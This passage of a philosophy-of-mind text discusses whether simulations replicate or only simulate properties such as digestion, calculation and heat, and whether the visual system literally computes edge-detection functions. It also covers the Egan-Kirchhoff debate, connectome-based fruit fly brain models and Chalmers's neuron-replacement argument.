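An engineer could connect two memory cells, R and F, so that at each step R takes the value of F and F takes the opposite of the value of R. The cells would go through the same four stages as the room and furnace and respond to interference in the same way. If someone cools the room by opening a window while the furnace is off, the furnace comes on. Similarly, if someone sets R to 0 while F is 0, F becomes 1. The cells are separate physical parts and make the right transition from every combination of values, so they meet the conditions that Putnam's rock failed.

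Harnad's remark that the computer has the wrong causal structure is therefore too broad. At this level of detail, the two cells have the same causal structure as the room and the furnace, whether or not anyone interprets them. But Harnad is right about heat, because the cells do not warm anything.

A system has a causal topology at every level of detail, and a model matches its target only at some levels. The two cells leave out the flame and the currents of air. If a hurricane program divides the atmosphere into boxes three kilometres wide, it can reproduce at most how the boxes affect one another, not how the molecules do. Juul (2019) argues similarly in *Virtual Reality* that virtual objects in games always implement some features of the things they are based on and leave out others.

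An ordinary laptop usually has one processor update all the values in turn, so R and F would affect each other only through the processor. Chalmers's definition allows this, because an indirect connection can preserve the same pattern of dependence as a direct one. Someone who thinks the parts must act on each other directly would say that most laptops don't reproduce the causal topology of what they simulate.

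### Flying, digestion and toothpaste

Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the system's causal topology. He lists the kinds of change he has in mind:

1. moving the system to another place
2. stretching, shrinking or distorting it
3. replacing small parts with others that do the same job in relation to their neighbours
4. replacing the links between parts while preserving the pattern of dependence, as when an electrical link replaces a mechanical one in a telephone exchange
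5. making any other change that leaves the pattern of interaction the same.

Most properties fail this test. These are Chalmers's examples:

| Property | Change that preserves the causal topology | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Move the aeroplane to the ground | It is no longer flying |
| Digesting | Gradually replace the parts involved with pieces of metal | Nothing breaks down food or extracts energy from it |
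| Being a tube of toothpaste | Deform the tube into a sphere, or replace the toothpaste with peanut butter | It is no longer a tube of toothpaste |

Being a hurricane is not an organizational invariant either, because a hurricane has to involve wind and air. Chalmers says that a running model with the same causal topology as its target replicates the target's organizational invariants and only simulates its other properties. So we have to ask of each property whether the model replicates it or only simulates it. The two memory cells, for example, really form a feedback loop with four stages, but they only simulate warmth.

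The example of flying depends on whether the air counts as part of the system. Moving the plane to the ground preserves its causal topology only if the air is not part of the system, because in flight the air and the wings push on each other. If the air is part of the system, one has to replace it with something that does the same job, such as machines that press on the wings as moving air would. The plane could then respond to its controls as it does in flight without leaving the hangar, so flying fails the test either way. With digestion, one has to replace the food as well, because otherwise a piece of metal that did the same job as part of the stomach would have to break down real food.

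### A simulated calculator that adds

According to Juul, Chalmers holds that a virtual calculator is a real calculator if it performs calculations. Suppose a program simulates every gate in a pocket calculator. A user clicks 53 + 47 on the screen, the simulated gates respond as the real ones would, and the screen shows 100. This answer is as useful as one from a physical calculator, whereas simulated rain can't water a garden. In Hofstadter's (1981) dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, one student raises this point against another, Pat, who holds that a simulation is never the real thing. Pat concedes that a computer's calculations are "not exactly fake", since the answers are right.

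The simulated calculator doesn't have the real one's weight and doesn't fit in a pocket. But none of the changes on Chalmers's list seems to stop a calculator from adding. One could move it, stretch it, or replace its circuits with water pipes and valves, and it would still add.

A calculator's causal topology doesn't settle whether its circuit computes n + m or n + m + 1, because that depends on which voltage counts as 1. But the simulated calculator has the same keys and numerals as the real one, so it adds if the real one does, provided people read both the same way.

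Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, but this doesn't mean that every virtual object is an example of the thing it is named after. In *Le virtuel et le réel*, a French translation of the paper, he suggests that a virtual kitten is not a kitten but that a virtual library is a library. He also says that two friends who talk in the online world Second Life are having a real conversation. The library and the conversation depend on people reading and talking as well as on what happens inside the computer. *Against virtual inflationism* argues that we can only virtualize things that are social or inherently based on rules. Libraries, conversations and calculations qualify on this view, but kittens and hurricanes don't.

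### Digesting and computing

On Chalmers's account of implementation, every physical system carries out some computation, so a stomach does too. This might seem to make it uninformative to say that anything computes. Chalmers replies that the stomach's computation has nothing to do with why it counts as digesting:

1. A stomach implements some computation, C.
2. Another system, such as the workstation on Chalmers's desk, could implement C without digesting anything.
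3. So the stomach does not digest in virtue of implementing C.

For example, C might have the states empty, full and half empty. A meal takes the stomach from empty to full, and it then becomes half empty and finally empty again. A computer can go through three corresponding states, with a key press instead of a meal, without breaking down any food. A more detailed C would make no difference. One with a part for every molecule in the stomach would need an enormous computer, but that computer still wouldn't contain any acid or food.

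The phrase "in virtue of" marks the difference between carrying out a computation and being constituted by one. The stomach carries out a computation C if its causal structure matches C. C constitutes digestion only if carrying out C is all there is to digesting, in which case anything that carried out C would digest. So one can accept that stomachs, planets and bridges compute and still deny that digesting, orbiting or swaying consists in computing. Müller's hurricane argument opposes the view that physical processes are nothing but computation, whereas Chalmers's argument also applies to people who think only that stomachs compute.

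The argument is better at showing that a computation doesn't give a system a property than at showing that it does. If even one system carries out C without digesting, then C is not enough for digestion. But even if everything that carries out a certain computation has some property, the computation may not be the reason. For example, every physical system that computes takes up space, but not in virtue of computing. Chalmers explains "in virtue of" by saying that any system that implements one of a certain class of computations would have the property. Taking up space meets this condition, so to exclude it we also have to ask whether the computation explains the property. The calculator's computation explains why it shows 100, but not why it takes up space.

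Searle had also said that his stomach instantiates any number of computer programs. He and Chalmers therefore agree about digestion but disagree about which other properties are like it.

### Wetness from the inside

In Hofstadter's dialogue, Sandy, a philosophy student, objects to judging a simulated hurricane from outside. Nobody in the machine room gets wet, but a detailed enough program could include simulated people on the ground. Sandy says that they would experience the wind and rain as we do, and that for them the hurricane would be genuine. To see the storm from outside, we would need "computational glasses", a way of decoding the computer's memory. We would then find the damage in broken links between pieces of data, not in broken wires. Sandy compares this decoding to recognizing a person at the other end of a radio link from Morse code alone.

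Pat replies that a real person is sending the Morse code, whereas there is no real storm behind the simulation. Chris, a physics student, objects that with the right glasses one could call anything a hurricane. This objection is serious when people invent the decoding afterwards, as Putnam did with the rock. But programmers decide beforehand which numbers stand for wind and rain, and a good program would also show how the storm would change if the sea were warmer. The decoding therefore reveals a real pattern in the computer.

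Calling this pattern a hurricane is a further step. Sandy admits that the label is "pretty silly", but is tempted to use it again when imagining a simulation of every atom in the storm, which would share all of the storm's abstract structure. A simulated hurricane has no moving air, so it differs from cases where scientists extend a familiar word, such as "starquakes" on neutron stars, in which matter really shakes. Chris suggests that Sandy is stretching the word "be" rather than "hurricane".

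Sandy's reply also requires simulated people who can experience things. A hurricane program that contains only air and water has nobody inside it to get wet. If it does contain people, the rain feels wet to them only if simulated people can feel. Searle denies that running a program is enough for a mind, so an example that depends on their having feelings will not persuade him.

In *Appearance and Reality*, Harnad thinks people who judge a simulation from the inside are confusing simulation with virtual reality. A simulated coconut can look and feel like a coconut to a real person wearing goggles and gloves connected to the computer. Simulating the goggles, the gloves and the person as well would only add more simulation, with no real person left to see or feel anything. He concludes that a simulated coconut isn't a coconut, or any other kind of fruit in another world.

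Chalmers has developed a more careful version of the inside view. In a 2003 essay on the film *The Matrix*, as he recalls in *Le virtuel et le réel*, he argued that if we turned out to be living in a perfect and permanent simulation, tables would still exist, as digital objects made of bits. By the same reasoning, the hurricanes we have always known would be digital, and we would still be right to call them hurricanes. But if our hurricanes are made of moving air, this argument gives us no reason to call a forecaster's program a hurricane. Lifelong inhabitants of a simulation could therefore be right to call their rain wet even if Searle is right that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet in our sense.

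### Properties that only one observer can detect

Harnad's further objection to organizational invariants rests on the fact that only the person who has a feeling can observe it. We can check with a thermometer whether a simulated furnace gives off the right heat, and we can see that a simulated heart pumps no blood. But if feeling depended on physical properties that a model lacked, as heating does, nobody outside the model could tell that the feeling was missing. Harnad thinks this is the only reason it seems plausible that a model would reproduce feeling. He adds that if one assumes from the start that the model acts exactly like the original, no difference will show.

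Chalmers says that a hurricane is not an organizational invariant because wind and air are essential to the idea of a hurricane. We can know this without inspecting a computer, and his argument doesn't rely on feelings being hard to observe. He finds no such obvious obstacle for mental properties, and he argues separately for their invariance by considering what happens when neurons are gradually replaced with silicon chips.

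The lack of an obvious obstacle is weak evidence by itself. People knew what heat felt like long before they knew what it was, and they couldn't have worked out from the feeling alone whether a model of a fire would be hot. But Harnad's objection doesn't show that feeling is like heat, and he doesn't claim it does. If outside observers can't confirm that a model has a feeling, they can't confirm that it lacks one either. Measurement therefore can't settle the question, which depends largely on whether Chalmers's separate argument is circular.

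## Does the visual system compute, or is it only modelled that way?

Astrophysicists build computer models of galaxies and black holes, but none of them says that a galaxy computes. Neuroscientists model brains in much the same way, but many of them also say that the brain itself computes. Maley points out that computational neuroscientists therefore have two projects, studying neural systems with computer models and working out what those systems compute, and don't always distinguish between them. Shagrir found the phrase "the CNS computes" (the CNS is the central nervous system) dozens of times, if not hundreds, in a book by the neuroscientists Shadmehr and Wise on how people reach for things.

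The example philosophers discuss most is a theory of how the visual system finds the edges of objects. It includes an exact formula, and researchers have recorded the activity of many of the cells involved.

### Finding an edge

Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, start from the fact that the brightness of an image usually changes sharply at the boundary of an object, a shadow or a mark. Here is the brightness at six points in a row, with an edge in the middle:

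```
brightness            10    10    10    50    50    50
first differences         0     0    40     0     0
second differences           0    40   -40     0
```

Each first difference is the change in brightness from one point to the next, and each second difference is the change from one first difference to the next. The second differences go from positive to negative at the edge. Marr and Hildreth call this a zero-crossing.

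One could also find the edge where the first difference is largest. But in a two-dimensional image, the first difference depends on the direction of measurement, so this method needs separate filters for different directions. The Laplacian is the sum of the second derivatives from left to right and from top to bottom. It is the same whichever way the image is turned, so one filter is enough for all directions.

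Small variations in brightness cause trouble for this method. Suppose the same edge has a slight flicker on both sides:

```
brightness            12    10    12    10    52    50    52    50
second differences           4    -4    44   -44     4    -4
```

The sign now changes five times, although there is only one real edge. To reduce the flicker, one can first replace each brightness with an average that gives half the weight to the point itself and a quarter to each neighbour:

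```
smoothed brightness         11    11    21    41    51    51
second differences                10    10   -10   -10
```

Only the zero-crossing at the edge remains. This average happens to cancel this flicker completely, whereas random speckle would only become weaker.

Marr and Hildreth smooth the image with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights. They wanted a filter that averages only nearby points and also removes fine detail cleanly. These aims conflict, and the Gaussian is the best compromise. Wider Gaussians keep only larger-scale changes in brightness, so Marr and Hildreth apply several widths to the same image and look for zero-crossings in each result. An edge that appears at several neighbouring widths probably comes from something in the scene.

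One filter can do the smoothing and the differencing together. In the example, its weights are ¼, 0, −½, 0 and ¼, which add up to zero, so it gives zero wherever the brightness is uniform. The full two-dimensional version is the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

(∇²G) ∗ I(x, y)

Here, I is the image, G is the Gaussian and ∇² is the Laplacian. The star stands for convolution, which centres the filter on each point in turn, multiplies each brightness by the weight over it and adds the products.

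### What the cells do

Ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the brain. *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection* explains that each cell responds to light in a small patch of the retina, with light in the centre exciting the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibiting it. Other ganglion cells have the opposite arrangement. The standard model of such a cell is a narrow Gaussian minus a wider one. Marr and Hildreth show that this difference approaches their own filter as the two widths become more alike.

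A cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second, so the negative numbers need a separate explanation. According to *Design and Simulation of a Hierarchical Parallel Distributed Processing Model*, the retina has separate ON and OFF pathways for positive and negative values. In the six-point example, one kind of cell would signal the 40 and the other the −40. A later cell that responded only when both were active side by side would mark the edge. Marr and Hildreth suggested that the "simple cells" of the visual cortex do something like this, and *Zero-crossing detectors in primary visual cortex?* later reported cortical cells whose sensitive areas have roughly the layout this requires.

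The match is far from complete. The difference of Gaussians describes the ganglion cells called X cells quite well but fails for those called Y cells. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* reports that in the cat's lateral geniculate nucleus, the brain region that forms the next stage, the difference of Gaussians fits cells only with added smoothing over time and a contrast gain control. The gain control adjusts the cells' sensitivity to the contrast of the image. Marr and Hildreth's filter has no such adjustment, so doubling the contrast always doubles its output. Marr and Hildreth also said that their proposal about simple cells was incomplete because it ignored that many of these cells respond to movement in only one direction.

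### Explaining vision by a function

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, Egan uses Marr's theory to illustrate what she calls function-theoretic explanation. A researcher starts with something an animal can do, such as seeing where one object ends and another begins. They then propose that part of the animal computes a certain mathematical function, and show why computing it gives the animal that ability in its normal surroundings.

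The surroundings matter because the function itself has nothing to do with vision. The Laplacian of a Gaussian helps us see only because, in our world, sharp changes in brightness tend to coincide with the boundaries of things. Egan gives a similar account of the vision scientist Shimon Ullman's theory that the visual system works out the shape of a moving object from three views of four points on it. The calculation gives the right shape only if the object is rigid, as most moving objects are.

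Egan takes the claim that cells compute the function to be about the cells' causes and effects. It requires a mapping like the one she uses for addition in a calculator, but with light intensities as inputs and how intensity changes across the image as the output. She intends this as a literal, though simplified, description of the visual system.

### Kirchhoff's objection

Kirchhoff disagrees in his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). As he puts it in *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff’s The Idealized Mind*, "the brain does not literally compute". He thinks that computation is a useful fiction in neuroscience, like the frictionless planes of physics. In *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, part of a discussion of the book on the Brains blog, he identifies three idealizations in the formula for edge detection:

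1. It treats the image as a continuous pattern of light without any noise.
2. Convolution extends over an infinite area, which no neuron could cover.
3. The Laplacian has unlimited precision, whereas neurons behave partly at random.

He concludes that the visual system doesn't have the properties of the function, so anyone who says it computes the function has confused the model with the system it describes.

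These idealizations matter less than he suggests. The formula can be applied to a noisy image as easily as to a clean one, and noise is the reason for including the Gaussian. The infinite area makes almost no difference to the result, because at 5σ from the centre, where σ is the width of the Gaussian, the filter's weight is less than one twenty-thousandth of its central value. The third point is true, but it shows only that neurons can't compute the function exactly.

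In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan replies that a model can be approximately true. Researchers can revise it as they learn more about how people see or how the cells are connected, without treating it as a fiction in the meantime. She answers the charge about maps and territories by pointing out that one has to know which features of a map are supposed to describe the land. Colours may stand for height or political boundaries, or may just make the map easier to read. Similarly, someone who uses the formula to describe the retina doesn't have to say that the retina is infinitely wide.

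Kirchhoff had also said that the function idealizes vision by leaving out the surroundings in which it takes place. Egan answers that every theory leaves something out, and must do so to apply at more than one place and time.

Her main objection to his argument is that if idealization prevents brains from computing, it also prevents laptops from computing, since laptops are noisy and finite too.

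### Ideal gases

Kirchhoff defended his view in the comments below his reply with a comparison to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Physicists derive the law by assuming, among other things, that the molecules don't attract or repel one another. The law works well for real gases under ordinary conditions, but nobody concludes that real gas molecules exert no such forces. In the same way, Kirchhoff argued, a researcher can use the Laplacian of a Gaussian to model the visual system without attributing the function to the neurons.

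The comparison also helps Egan. Physicists say that halving the volume of a real gas at a constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure, even though they don't attribute the false assumption to the gas. Egan can likewise say that a real ganglion cell's firing depends roughly on the light in the centre minus the light in the surround. Kirchhoff's own theory of idealization seems to allow this. In *Author’s Reply to Zoe Drayson*, he says that most models mix idealized parts, which are tools and neither true nor false of the target, with parts that may represent it.

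The ideal gas law is approximately true of a gas, and an equation approximately describes the sway of the Millennium Bridge, but nobody says that the gas computes its pressure or that the bridge computes its sway. So Kirchhoff is right that a good formula isn't enough to show that neurons compute, but it wouldn't be enough even if it contained no idealizations.

Egan then asked whether her hand calculator adds. Kirchhoff replied that a calculator contains circuits, not numbers, so even here getting from the circuits to a sum takes an interpretation. He thought that being interpretable this way was too weak to show that the calculator really computes addition. Egan kept to her definition, which requires only a causal organization that can be interpreted as adding. In his last comment, Kirchhoff said that people can interpret a system in many ways, some of them wrong, so besides the interpretation,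 it must also be true that the system computes the function. He added that whether computers literally compute mattered little to him, since his concern was biology.

They never agreed on what would make this further claim true. Kirchhoff doesn't say what a system needs besides the right causal organization. Egan's condition alone also covers the footbridge that adds forces, so a further requirement is possible even if idealization is irrelevant.

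### Voltages, currents and plants

Maley agrees with Egan that Kirchhoff's argument would apply to electronic circuits as well as to brains, and worries that it extends even further. His first example is the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard model of how a nerve impulse travels along an axon, the long fibre of a nerve cell. The equations treat the voltage across the cell's membrane as changing smoothly, but the current is carried by separate charged atoms. Suppose the equations predict 45 millivolts at a certain moment. Maley asks whether Kirchhoff would let us conclude that the axon itself is at exactly or approximately 45 millivolts, or would say that the voltage belongs only to the model. It would be strange to say that it belongs only to the model, because neuroscientists measure these voltages.

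Maley's second example is electrical rather than biological. When components are connected in parallel, the total current is the sum of the currents through them, so 2 amps and 3 amps make 5. Adding is an operation on numbers, and the equation for total current is an idealization. Maley asks how we should describe what happens in the wires if this means that the total isn't literally the sum. Saying that a plant grew by a few centimetres raises the same problem, since nearly every measurement is an idealization too.

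These examples show that a mathematical description can be true of a physical thing even though it simplifies, but not that the thing computes. The currents add up whether or not they represent anything, and Maley himself thinks computing requires representation.

In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff accepts that no real computer can compute the exact Laplacian of a Gaussian, because it can't store an infinitely wide Gaussian or take a perfect derivative. But a computer can approximate the function to any finite precision. He compares this to the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics, which assumes an infinite population so that chance has no effect on how common each gene variant is. A computer can't store an infinite population, but it can still calculate the model's predictions as precisely as anyone likes. He concludes that computers can compute, while "we have no evidence that neural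 systems compute".

He doesn't discuss the axon's voltage or the parallel currents in this reply. His answer about computers also weakens his original argument. If a laptop can compute the function by approximating it, then neurons can't fail to compute it just because they only approximate it. He might say that a programmer can always give a laptop more digits, whereas noise limits a neuron's precision. But people computed for centuries with slide rules, which also have limited precision.

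Kirchhoff's remaining claim is that there is no evidence. He doubts that philosophers are close to a general theory of computation, or that such a theory would apply to brains if they found one. But without some account of what computing is, it is hard to say what he thinks the evidence has failed to show.

### Why the brain and not the planets

Shagrir thinks scientists describe a system as computing when they want to explain how it performs a semantic task, which is a task defined by what its inputs and outputs represent. Getting information about object boundaries from information about light is a semantic task, but staying in orbit, digesting food and washing clothes are not. He can therefore explain why scientists treat brains differently without relying on a sharp physical difference between brains and everything else.

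A description of the cells' chemistry and electricity could explain why one cell fires after another, but not why the second cell's firing carries information about edges rather than, say, colours. Shagrir argues that it carries this information because the mathematical relations between the signals match those between the things they represent.

Shagrir illustrates this with an imaginary cell that detects brown cows. One input is between 50 and 100 millivolts when something brown is in view, and the other is in that range when a cow is in view. The cell's output is in that range only when both inputs are. If a voltage in this range counts as 1, the cell is an AND gate. AND corresponds to a relation between the things represented, because brown cows are the things that belong to both the group of brown things and the group of cows. He assumes that both inputs concern the same object, so the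 output carries information about brown cows.

In edge detection, the cells' signals change suddenly where the light on the retina does, and the light changes suddenly at the boundaries of objects. If surfaces reflected light by very different laws, the same formula might still describe the cells, but their signals would no longer carry information about boundaries. In *The brain as a model of the world* (2014), Shagrir argues that much of computational neuroscience assumes this kind of match between the brain and its surroundings.

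Shagrir and Egan both need facts about the surroundings to explain vision, but they disagree about representation, as they do in the case of the artificial arm. Egan regards talk of cells "representing" edges as an informal gloss on the causal facts.

Shagrir admits that we could also assign semantic tasks to planets, so describing the brain as a computer is partly our decision. He argues that this doesn't make the science arbitrary, because researchers still have to discover what the brain represents and which operations it performs on those representations.

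But the decision has a basis in the brain itself. An animal that can't tell where a rock ends may walk into it, and later parts of the brain use signals from earlier parts to prevent this. Nothing in the solar system uses Jupiter's position to find out about something else. This difference would exist even if nobody had ever studied brains, so it is a better reason than our choice of what to explain for treating brains and planets differently.

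### Maley's case for an analog brain

Maley goes further than Shagrir and argues that brains literally compute, probably in an analog way. He thinks computer science can't settle whether brains compute, because it studies what computers can do once we know which things are computers. Similarly, we can't use number theory to find out how many clouds are in a photograph, although we can use it to check whether the number is prime once someone has decided how to count them.

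Ganglion cells seem to pass Maley's test, which requires a mechanism to manipulate representations through the property that does the representing. A typical cell fires faster when the centre of its patch is brighter than the surround, so one magnitude, the firing rate, represents another, the contrast. The impulses are all-or-nothing, but Maley allows analog representations to change in steps. The cells that receive the impulses respond to the firing rate, which is the property that represents the contrast.

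On this view, the brain doesn't need software or programmability to compute, since many analog computers had neither. It also does much that isn't computing, such as keeping its cells alive, just as heat flows through a laptop without being part of its calculations.

Maley stresses that his claim could turn out to be false, as it would be for a circuit that contained no representations, or whose mechanisms responded to something other than the property that did the representing. He thinks brains clearly do compute, partly because nearly everyone in cognitive science accepts that they contain representations. This won't persuade Kirchhoff, who regards neural representation as another idealization. Maley would do better to rely on something like Bechtel's account of the steam-engine governor, in which representation depends on what a signal does for its user, because researchers can investigate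 that by experiment.

### Evidence of computing a function

A formula that summarizes recorded responses may only fit them, as Putnam's labels fitted his rock. Egan notes that a definite function also predicts what a circuit will do in many new cases. For example, a filter fitted to a cell's responses to small spots of light should also predict its responses to stripes. The difference of Gaussians failed for Y cells and could have failed for X cells too, so its success with X cells is some evidence for the model.

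The evidence should also count against rival functions. Richmond's example is colour vision, where scientists argue that the brain takes differences between the signals from different kinds of light-sensitive cells and doesn't simply add them. If the brain trivially did both, neither theory would predict anything that the other didn't. A uniformly bright screen is a useful test for ganglion cells. A cell that averaged the light would respond strongly, but Halassa explains in *Is the Brain a Computer?* that ganglion cells respond very little, because the centre and the surround nearly cancel. This excludes averaging but doesn't distinguish the Laplacian of a Gaussian from a difference of two Gaussians of similar widths. The evidence therefore supports a family of similar functions, not Marr and Hildreth's exact formula.

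A system's errors can be better evidence of what it computes than its successes. Egan points out in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* (2012) that a hypothesis about what a system computes may predict a pattern of errors. For example, Marr and Hildreth's filter puts an edge slightly to one side of its true position if the brightness varies very unevenly along it. If people misplaced such edges in the same direction and by a similar amount, this would be good evidence that their visual systems use a filter of this kind.

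People can hold their eyes still in any position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so the brain must keep some record of where the eyes are pointing. Egan describes a theory by Seung and colleagues in which a circuit calculates eye position by integration, adding up velocity over time. A signal for 100 degrees a second that lasts a tenth of a second moves the eyes by 10 degrees, and the circuit has to hold that total after the signal stops. Halassa notes that a single neuron can't hold it, because its charge leaks away, so the circuit needs neurons that keep exciting one another. If the excitation were too weak and the total fell by 5 per cent each second, a 10-degree turn would shrink to about 6 degrees in ten seconds. The theory therefore predicts that damage to the connections between these neurons will make the eyes drift back.

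Philosophers disagree about how much researchers must know about a circuit's parts to explain it. David Kaplan holds that a model explains something only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism and its equations correspond to causal relations between them. Egan thinks this is too strict. Seung's theory explained how the eyes stay still before anyone had matched its variables to parts of the brain, and Marr's formula doesn't describe parts at all.

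Egan is right that an explanation can be useful before anyone knows the parts. But experiments on the parts can show whether a circuit produces its output the way a theory requires. For instance, blocking the signals from a ganglion cell's surround should make the cell start responding strongly to a uniformly bright screen.

The Zipser-Andersen model offers some evidence about how the brain works out where an object is relative to the head. To do this, the brain has to combine the object's position on the retina with the direction of the eyes. If the eyes point 20 degrees to the right and the object appears 10 degrees to the right of where they are looking, it is 30 degrees to the right of the head. In a region of the monkey's brain called area 7a, researchers found that 15 per cent of the cells they sampled responded only to eye position, 21 per cent only to position on the retina, and 57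 per cent to a combination of the two. David Zipser and Richard Andersen then trained an artificial neural network to do the same task, and its middle units came to behave like the cells that responded to the combination. This makes it more believable that the brain solves the problem in a similar way. But Shagrir notes that nobody has clearly shown that the brain contains cells like the network's output units. Kaplan adds that rival models also have some experimental support, so he thinks this one shows only how the brain might do it.

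A signal must also affect what the animal does. Experimenters usually identify a neural signal by finding activity that rises and falls with something they control, such as the position of a stripe. Egan accepts this method in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*. But blood flow in the visual cortex also changes with what a person sees, and there is little reason to think that the brain uses blood flow to find edges. To show that an animal uses a circuit's output, experimenters would have to change that output and see whether the animal misjudges where things are.

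Egan argues that requiring a computing system to be usable also rules out rocks. Even if some pattern of tiny changes in a rock matched addition, people couldn't detect the changes, so they couldn't use the rock to add. Neurons likewise respond only to fairly large changes in other neurons, which limits which mappings between neural activity and mathematical functions could matter to an animal.

A footbridge would pass some of these tests. Its equation predicts how it will sway in new cases, and engineers can change its stiffness or damping and get the results they expect. But no part of an ordinary bridge uses the deck's position as information about anything, and an unexpected position is not an error by the bridge. If experiments show that a neural circuit follows a function in new cases, goes wrong in the way the function predicts, and supplies results that the animal relies on, then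 it has what people usually look for in a device that computes. Kirchhoff could accept all those findings and still refuse to say that the circuit computes, but he would then have to explain what a laptop has that the circuit lacks.

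## Would a computer running a brain model have a mind?

Neuroscientists can now run a model of an entire fruit fly brain, as well as of small circuits like those that find edges and steady the eyes. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which was built from a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. The model has 127,400 neurons, and the wiring diagram has about 50 million synapses.

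### A fly's brain as a program

Each model neuron has a voltage, v, and an input from other neurons, g. Both are in millivolts, and they change each millisecond as follows:

```
rate of change of v = (−52 − v + g) / 20
rate of change of g = −g / 5
```

Without input, v drifts back to −52. If v rises above −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. Its signal reaches other neurons 1.8 milliseconds later and adds 0.275 to g for each excitatory synapse, or subtracts 0.275 for each inhibitory one. Because g fades quickly and v responds slowly, a single burst of signals makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

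In Shiu and colleagues' model, every neuron has the same settings, and none fires unless something stimulates it. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the differences between their receptors, electrical synapses, hunger, and neuropeptides, which are chemical signals that can act over long distances.

The model still does well. When its sugar-sensing neurons fire at a moderate rate, so does MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. Earlier work suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt, but in the model they made MN9 fire less. As the model predicted, real flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar less often when researchers used light to activate these neurons.

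Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions, and 91 per cent were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because 106 of the predictions were about whether a cell type makes a fly extend its proboscis, and most cell types don't. The model was right for 101 of the 106, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 92. Without those predictions, the figure is 84 per cent.

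Some of the errors probably come from what the model omits. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but doesn't make MN9 fire in the model. Phantom inhibits other inhibitory neurons, which may be active in a real fly. In the model they are already silent, so inhibiting them changes nothing.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the same neuron settings for a wiring diagram that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They connected the network of 172,433 neurons to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine walled arenas, but only 18 per cent after they shuffled which neurons connected to which.

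But the network does only part of the steering. A hand-written rule turns the body based on the difference in odour between left and right, and the network supplies a number for how attractive the odour is. In a smaller arena, the fly found no odour sources after the researchers removed the brain region that produces this number. When they held the number constant at a suitable value by hand, the fly found them all.

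They also tested 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour, and seven worked as expected. One of those that failed triggers an emergency take-off in a real fly. It relies partly on electrical synapses, which the wiring diagram doesn't record, and it worked once the researchers added a substitute for them.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon Systems announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain, but the company's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the simulated fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a virtual fly's body. They had trained the connection between the network and the body to imitate real flies, and Minnick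 and colleagues point out that such training can produce the right movements however the network is wired.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. A wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. So someone who thinks the right program would have a mind can still doubt that virtual fly brains do.

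### Putnam's machine tables

Suppose someone made a model of a human brain that included everything that affects what a person thinks, says and does. Hilary Putnam's early view, machine functionalism, implies that a computer running it would have a mind. On this view, a mental state is a state in a machine table like those that define Turing machines. Here is a toy table for pain:

| Present state | Input | Output | Next state |
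|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | no injury | nothing | Calm |
| Calm | injury | pull away | Pain |
| Pain | no injury | rub the sore place | Calm |
| Pain | injury | cry out | Pain |

A real table would be far longer but would work the same way. On this view, to be in pain is to be in whatever state plays the role of "Pain" in the table, whether neurons or transistors produce it. What a creature does when injured also depends on the state it is already in, so the view is not just about behaviour.

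In Bishop and Nasuto's reconstruction of Putnam's argument, different kinds of animal can be in the same psychological state, just as different kinds of hardware can run the same Turing machine. A psychological state is also the state it is because of the role it plays. Putnam thought the best explanation was that psychological states are states of a Turing machine.

But a heart is also defined by its role, and a simulated heart pumps no blood. This illustrates Piccinini's point that functionalism does not entail computational functionalism. Pain could likewise be defined by its role and still require something that no program provides.

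Machine tables also have the weakness that let the zero box count as a prime tester, so Chalmers uses his stricter standard in his own argument about minds. That standard requires a match between the parts of the two systems.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that experience is an organizational invariant, meaning that any system with the same causal organization as a conscious system has exactly the same experiences. The match must be detailed enough to fix everything the system would do, and he suggests that for a brain, matching at the level of neurons is probably enough.

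He argues for this by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same organization as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same signals. The rest of the brain carries on as before.
3. Replace a neighbouring neuron, let the two chips communicate digitally, and continue until no neurons remain. The person's behaviour never changes, and the final system is a copy of Robot.
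4. The person had rich experiences at the start and has none at the end, so experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
5. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law has a sudden jump like this.
6. If it fades, there is someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red, but he experiences only a faint pink. He is rational and attentive, yet systematically wrong about his own experience.

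Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that Robot probably has experiences. He presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He is asking what the laws of nature allow, so it doesn't matter that we can imagine someone like Joe.

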